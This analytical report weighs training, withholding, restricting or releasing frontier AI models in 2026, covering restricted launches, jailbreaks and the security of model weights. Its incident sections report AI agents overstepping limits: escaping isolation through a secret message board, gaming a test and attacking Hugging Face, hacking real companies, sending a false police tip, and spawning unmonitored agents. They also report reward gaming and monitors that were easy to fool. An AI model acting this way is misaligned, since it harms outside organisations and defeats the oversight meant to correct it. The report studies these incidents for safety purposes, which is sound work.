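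Rate limits cap how many requests a user can make in a given time, which slows anyone trying thousands of prompts to defeat the safeguards or collecting answers to train a copy of the model. Limits on the number of users leave fewer accounts for an intruder to steal. If an organisation in either of the two higher tiers exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

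All of this works only because the developer controls the weights, even when a cloud provider hosts the model.

### Mythos Preview's restricted launch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make this model generally available, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try new safeguards on a weaker model.

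Early on, the model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It found another in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the problem. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This number probably overstates how much safer the world had become, because flaws were being found faster than they could be verified, disclosed and patched, and attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is fixed.

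Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

After the public had waited nine weeks, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June and moved the Glasswing partners to Claude Mythos 5. A week earlier, it had written that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. Anthropic had presumably almost finished such safeguards by then, since outside testers and its own staff had been attacking Fable's for weeks. Even so, the sequence makes it hard to tell how much the timing of the restriction's end depended on evidence from the partners rather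 than on whether the product was ready.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. The government had never before pre-emptively asked an American AI company to restrict a launch. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that Sam Altman had told staff the government would approve access customer by customer.

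The restriction lasted 13 days, until the broad release on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). OpenAI had complied but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI described its limits as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). That June, President Trump had signed an order for a framework that let companies voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. But two weeks before the preview, the government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

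OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate customers could still do their work. Twenty approved companies could tell it a lot about unnecessary refusals but much less about misuse, since trusted partners have little reason to attack the safeguards. To test resistance to misuse, OpenAI relied more on human testers and on automated searches for ways around the safeguards, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips.

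### Trusted access for security and biology

Other schemes have no planned end. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access that OpenAI set up in May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got fewer refusals, and a smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained that version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more skilled. Verified defenders still could not use GPT-5.5 to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into other people's systems.

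OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, as a preview to eligible institutions. OpenAI's *Request access* requires institutions to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, name someone accountable for safety, and have procedures for reporting misconduct and preventing misuse by insiders. The person who applies must also pass a government ID check.

Anthropic expanded access for biology more slowly. It told researchers that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries, so researchers would have to use the weaker Opus models for the time being. R&D World reported that selected US organisations were getting Mythos through an invitation-only programme developed with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply.

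OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should give a meaningful advantage to those who defend against biological threats. But this advantage takes longer to build than in cybersecurity, because a software company can send a patch to all its users within days, while a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured. A developer would probably have to restrict access to a model for years to give biodefence a comparable head start.

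### What restriction leaves open

Choosing users carefully does nothing about the internal channels, and it creates a new group of people through whom access can leak.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted launch. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was located. They had been using it regularly for two weeks when the story appeared, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

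David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but a lucky guess by a contractor's acquaintances is poor evidence of that. The group apparently kept its access for two weeks, perhaps because its harmless requests didn't trigger filters for dangerous content. So a developer also has to check who is sending requests, including those that come through its suppliers' accounts.

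Users can also get round safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that makes a model give answers it should refuse. Amazon researchers found one that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. The jailbreak was probably not very dangerous, because weaker models could find the same flaws and all the models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and the classifier it trained in response flags harmless coding requests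 more often.

The episode also shows how quickly a developer can withdraw access. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday and announced the same day that it was disabling both models. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again (about 100, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. With better identity checks, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers throughout.

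Finally, chosen users can distil the model. Several Glasswing partners, including Google and Amazon, develop AI models. Anthropic's rules for security firms offer some protection, because a firm that uses the models for a client may hand over only finished work that its staff have reviewed. The client never sees the raw output, but the firm does. Distillation can work with relatively few answers, so rate limits and searches for unusually heavy use may miss a user who collects them slowly.

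### Who is left out, and who decides

Restricted access favours organisations that are already powerful. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's largest companies, while Lindner expects smaller firms to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. One reply is that the partners maintain software that everyone else depends on. A repair to Firefox protects people who have no access to Mythos, and Anthropic estimates that, for most of the 150 newer partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help volunteers secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

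This reply works well for widely used software and less well for a hospital that runs its own unusual system. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities, about a thousand times as many as are in the expanded Glasswing programme. The Defense tier, which is open to individuals with a paid subscription, goes much further towards meeting that need. But the more people a scheme admits, the more it resembles general release, where it is hard to spot the few who mean harm.

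A private company also decides who counts as legitimate. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for rejecting an applicant, including the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are defensible, but they are also political judgements. The US government helps review the highest tier, which may not reassure a foreign electricity company. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but only to the same company.

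Publishing the criteria at least lets outsiders criticise them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent and fair process set by statute. The same standard could apply to decisions about individual customers, with an independent body to hear appeals. Without such a body, applicants have little protection if a developer favours its business partners or a government favours its friends.

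### Open weights

Restricting access also gains less time if somebody else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that lag still held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview sometime between September 2026 and February 2028. Rival closed models can catch up sooner. By 26 June, less than three months after the Glasswing launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits.

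Restricting access is meant to give defenders only a temporary head start. Critics may conclude that this makes it pointless, but its value depends on how much defenders repair before attackers catch up. How quickly flaws can be patched therefore matters more than how many are found. A five-month lead is very useful if maintainers can fix the worst flaws in that time.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer restrict access to it. Anyone can run the model on their own machines, where nobody checks their identity, keeps records for the developer or limits the number of requests. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can cheaply fine-tune away the safeguards, and that even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. A licence can prohibit dangerous uses but is hard to enforce. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes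 despite an explicit ban. If a developer discovers a serious danger after publication, it can warn people and release a safer version, but it cannot do what Anthropic did on 12 June.

Open weights answer the two objections about fairness, since nobody has to apply and no company or government can shut out a user it dislikes. For models with modest capabilities, that fairness may well be worth the loss of control. Özcan and colleagues would base a model's openness on a rigorous risk assessment, and would have developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be managed. In mid-2025, they found no common standard for that decision, so one company could publish weights that another would have considered too dangerous to publish.

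## How much harm happens before release

A developer removes less risk by withholding a model if serious harm can happen during training, testing and internal use than if it requires outside users, such as criminals looking for help with an attack.

In January 2025, METR argued that companies and evaluators, itself included, focused too much on testing models just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, where the main risk is to the customer. A powerful model can also harm people who never use it, through theft of its weights, misuse by staff, or agents that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. METR compared developing such models to research on dangerous pathogens, which needs strong security long before there is any product. It also noted that training is the hardest step to undo, because somebody can still steal the weights after a run stops. METR wanted companies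 to test for dangerous capabilities before staff used a model widely, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle.

METR accepted that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers. For dangers that such testing would not prevent, it argued from analogies and from what future models might do. By the summer of 2026, real incidents had occurred.

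### The message board in OpenAI's training runs

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents in these runs (copies of a model, each working on its own task) were not supposed to communicate with each other or use the internet. But some of their tasks were accidentally impossible without outside help. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to reach the internet.

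An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled later alarms did not realise how significant it was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. By 4 July, the agents had administrator control of the store and were using it so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

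The immediate damage was slight. There was an outage, and in a separate case agents used other people's exposed login tokens to create an unauthorised page on Hugging Face. The effect on the models probably mattered more. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to one of the models and found that, as training went on, agents probed forbidden systems more often and serious unauthorised communication between them increased. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour because it helped agents complete their tasks.

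### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents built a new message board while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It later let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face.

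Most of these agents ran on a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI had no plans to release, and this model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Customers got GPT-5.6 during these events, but with safeguards that the test version lacked.

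The agents' goal was to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

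Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines. They took passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data into public datasets. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster there by 19 July. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products. The published accounts of this serious intrusion describe stolen data and credentials, but no physical harm or long shutdown.

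Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's security team received an alert about the company's own systems on 19 July and connected the two incidents on 20 July. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and had stopped all training and use of the main model by 25 July.

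OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of agents in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff had received an alert and let the test continue.

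OpenAI also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to try to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This suggests a model may be more dangerous in the form its developer tests than in the form the public receives.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and could examine only the events of 7–13 July. They could not query the main model and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact their report, but they said they had noted any important redactions. Readers commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to the narrow scope, and one argued that the investigation should not be called independent. The basic facts of the attack are fairly well established, because credentials OpenAI found among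 the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had identified as stolen. There is less evidence about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

### Anthropic's models on real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

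In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security firm's infrastructure. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

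Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It disclosed all four cases to investors in October.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second account fits the evidence better, because an open internet connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real.

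A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives some idea of how often this happens when a model has internet access. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge without its usual cyber safeguards and deliberately left the internet on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review. The rate in Anthropic's tests was therefore probably low more because the models couldn't reach the internet in most of them than because the models showed restraint. But one challenge cannot give a general rate. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute had not told the model to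 avoid the internet and did not know when the model understood that its actions were real.

Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on 9 October, not all of them involving hacking challenges. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a made-up tip. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Claude models had also exploited flaws on outside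 servers and bypassed restrictions on paid data. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

### Which option would have prevented each incident

Not training a model would have prevented all of its actions. The table compares two less drastic options with simpler measures.

| Incident | Withholding release | Training a narrower model | Simpler measures |
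|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board | No; OpenAI did not plan to release the models | Perhaps, with less training in persistence and teamwork | Isolate agents from shared services; act on the first warnings |
| Hugging Face attack | No, for the main model | Probably, if it were much worse at hacking | Monitor the tests; remove impossible tasks |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | No | Only if it lacked even basic hacking skills | Disconnect the internet and check that it is off |
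| UK institute's test | Yes, if it also kept testers out | Possibly | Disconnect the internet, or stop runs that go out of bounds |
| False police tip | No; the model was working for Anthropic | No; filling in a form takes no special skill | Prohibit form submissions; block live websites |

Withholding a model would have prevented only the UK institute's incident, and only by denying access to an independent tester. A waiting period would not have stopped the police tip either, because Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since 2025, so any such period would have ended long before.

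The Hugging Face attack is a stronger argument for not training than Anthropic's four test incidents, because closing an internet connection would have prevented those. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but they found previously unknown flaws in the barrier. However, OpenAI had not yet tried monitoring the agents' reasoning during the test.

The attack also supports the case for training a different model. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training in persistence and teamwork, rather than its size, may have made it more dangerous. The 5% estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is only weak evidence for this, because it does not show how many agents of each kind were running.

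### Testing before the final checkpoint

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expects a capable misaligned model to do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, an evaluator who first sees the final checkpoint is too late to prevent that damage. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, but more time at that stage would not solve this problem.

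OpenAI's records support Hobbhahn on timing. The first note appeared two months before the attack, and the bad habits grew during training, so someone testing an earlier checkpoint might have noticed them. Anthropic has caught problems during training. In February 2026, it saw signs that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April, it stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

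To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed training can produce the kind of behaviour seen in July, though Anthropic does not think cheating was the only cause.

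Testing earlier also carries risk, since almost all the known incidents happened during training or tests. Running more tests on less finished models would create more chances for accidents unless the test environments improved too. Anthropic now asks outside partners to run cyber tests without internet access by default, confirm that each challenge is solvable, and watch the model in real time. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

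### METR's assessments in May and October

METR had been looking for this kind of danger before the July attack. In May it published a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covering 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used them. METR studied what the agents could do, how well aligned they were, and how closely the companies monitored them.

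METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. METR did not report that any agents had done this, but it documented dozens of cases, across all the major companies, in which agents had clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

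When David Rein attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring, he found that agents had very broad permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside the monitoring, and that the monitors were trivial to fool. But the danger still seemed limited, because the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process and could not yet do meaningful damage (Wiblin, 2026, *Landmark new METR report*). Two months after the report appeared, agents took control of an OpenAI research cluster. This does not refute the earlier judgement, because they were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control, but it does suggest that a judgement based on what models are bad at can go out of date quickly.

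The same problem affects METR's October review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

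This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, a developer gives up the main thing keeping the risk low when it trains a more capable model, and withholding that model from the public would not restore it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. That conclusion does not extend to deliberate misuse, because a general release gives many more people the opportunity to misuse a model.

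### What the known cases can establish

Companies can publish only the incidents they find, and finding them is difficult. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, which was discovered only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from tests unrelated to hacking. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four cases and no others as serious. That makes a large number of similar incidents at Anthropic less likely, although the company relied on one of its own models to judge the others.

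The selection can also make models look worse than they usually are. In cybersecurity tests, a model is told to attack something and rewarded for persistence, often with safeguards removed. Anthropic notes that these tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when helping an engineer write ordinary code.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies systematically log cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has since commissioned METR to investigate its four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, SecurityWeek reported. Such logs would also help in choosing between not training a model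 and not releasing it. Nobody can currently calculate what share of AI harm happens before release, because there is no full count of incidents either before or after release.

Most everyday harm probably comes after release, because a public model has far more users. The incidents of 2026 show that a model can also hurt outsiders before release, but the damage was limited and the developers had not taken obvious precautions. The incidents are a stronger reason to fix training and testing than to stop training. A model that got past hardened isolation and live monitoring would be much stronger evidence for stopping, because the developer would have fewer easy measures left to try.

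## How well weights can be protected

Every option except not training the model leaves weights that somebody could steal. A developer that holds the only copies can monitor a model's users and withdraw it within a day, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It can do neither with a stolen copy, and may not know that the copy exists. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that thieves could remove the safety measures and use the model for their own AI research.

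A thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research institute RAND, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By then, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and the French company Mistral had given a model to early customers. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in at the developer, which is a good reason to give chosen users access through an interface instead of sending them a copy.

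### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and estimated how feasible each type of attack would be for each group. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 types of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each of the report's five security levels describes the protection needed against one group. Each level generally adds defences against the attacks that its group could carry out but weaker groups could not.

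| Level | Attackers it should stop | Kind of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as software updates and strong logins |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Company-managed devices, encrypted storage, routine monitoring |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, interfaces that resist copying |
| 4 | Routine operations by states with strong hacking abilities | Stronger isolation, tight limits on outgoing data, protection of the weights while chips are using them |
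| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks and specialised hardware, probably with government help |

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. The top level, level 5, is especially hard to test. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for data centres, attackers at this level have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. A company trying to reach level 5 therefore has to prepare for techniques that its own testers may never have seen.

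### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, which include protecting weights against non-state attackers. The same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. Until then, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The revised policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

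Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed as out of scope the attackers best placed to steal a model: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. It defined these insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access.

The report also described ten security controls. A second employee must approve requests for access to weights, only approved software can run on staff devices, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Copying a two-terabyte model would take less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second but almost two days at 100 megabits per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*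 also lists ten controls, but says its public version omits caveats on six of them, without identifying which six.

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the story, cites two people familiar with the matter as the source for the rating. Anthropic disputed the story's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

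The rating is still plausible for Anthropic because the company's own account of its security nearly matches it. Level 3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, and Anthropic claims to protect against most criminals but not sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also acknowledged in its August report that neither it nor any other frontier developer can stop state attackers who use novel chains of previously unknown flaws. There is less public evidence to support the rating for OpenAI.

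Anthropic thinks the industry should do better than this. Its recommendations name RAND's level 4 and call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. AI companies are also recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

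Protecting weights may also get harder. Anthropic expects to use more computing providers, some with weaker security than others, and expects AI to help attackers faster than defenders can respond. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as safety measures, such as stricter identity checks on customers, close off easier routes to its models.

### Security incidents in 2026

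The best-known break-ins of 2026 involved no reported loss of weights. In October, eSecurity Planet reported that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. They reached salary records and internal messages in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and had not reached weights, source code or users' conversations.

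This incident shows that outsiders could get into part of the company quickly. It is weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which Anthropic keeps behind further barriers. Those barriers may have held, or Cathedral may never have seriously tried to cross them. A state could spend months on the same attack and use the internal messages to work out whose account to target next.

The same month, an OpenAI engineer was arrested on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anybody had accessed weights, and the engineer later pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device could have picked up conversations about how to train a model, though it could not have copied the weights.

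Attackers are also getting better tools. In September, a participant in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Security that could stop a criminal group in 2024 may not stop the same group once it has a capable AI agent.

In August, Anthropic disclosed one of the more worrying incidents, which was an accident. An employee whose AI use the company did not log had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring. Staff found out only because one of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs. An agent or intruder that quietly copied files would have been harder to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that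 would very likely have blocked this, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of such clusters.

The lack of any reported theft is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret and use the model. The incidents do not show that weights are easy to steal either, since none of them reached the weights.

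### How exposure grows with use

The options differ in how many machines hold the weights and which people could access them. Ordinary customers never have access to the weights, but serving those customers can require more data centres and help from cloud providers, whose staff may be able to access the machines.

| How the developer uses the model | Machines and sites | People who may be able to reach the weights | Data that has to leave |
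|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | The training cluster, then a small number of test machines | Training, safety and security staff | Very little |
| Internal use | Enough machines to serve the whole company | More researchers and engineers, and the agents they run | Moderate, mostly within the company |
| Restricted access | The developer's servers, and perhaps a cloud provider's | Some of the provider's staff as well | Answers to a limited number of users |
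| General release | Many data centres, often with several providers | Staff at each provider | Answers to millions of users |

A thief can hide stolen weights among legitimate outgoing data. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out four terabytes of text daily, twice the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. If a model is only being tested, its developer can limit outgoing data much more tightly. It could even put the model on an isolated network, which Nevo and colleagues considered difficult for commercial models because customers need them to be online. Withholding release makes the strongest security measures more practical, although a company loses some of this advantage if thousands of staff use the model every day.

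The evidence for this ordering is thin. In February 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, but ran some research models only internally. This suggests that release spreads a model more widely, though Anthropic's list does not show how many copies existed or how many people could access them. Delaney and colleagues suggest in a footnote that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder, but they give no measurements.

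Two things could narrow the gap between the options. Training has already put the weights on a very large cluster by the time a company decides whether to release a model, and researchers who modify a model may need more direct access than people who just use it. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common. A model on a hundred machines with loose access rules could be easier to steal than one on ten thousand machines where nobody can read the weights.

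A withheld model can also be a more valuable target. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticised Anthropic for still treating state attackers as outside the scope of its security. Developers also keep internal versions of models without the usual safety filters, which a thief would otherwise have to remove. Acharya and Delaney judge that the industry's security is probably too weak to protect internal models from states.

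Keeping a model in a small test environment probably makes theft less likely, especially by criminals, but it is much less certain to stop a state that badly wants the model. That risk is removed only if the model is never trained. Delaying the training run, as Anthropic did, postpones it.

### Weights, training methods and outputs

Even if no one steals a model's weights, a spy can steal the methods for training it, or a rival can copy some of its abilities by collecting its outputs.

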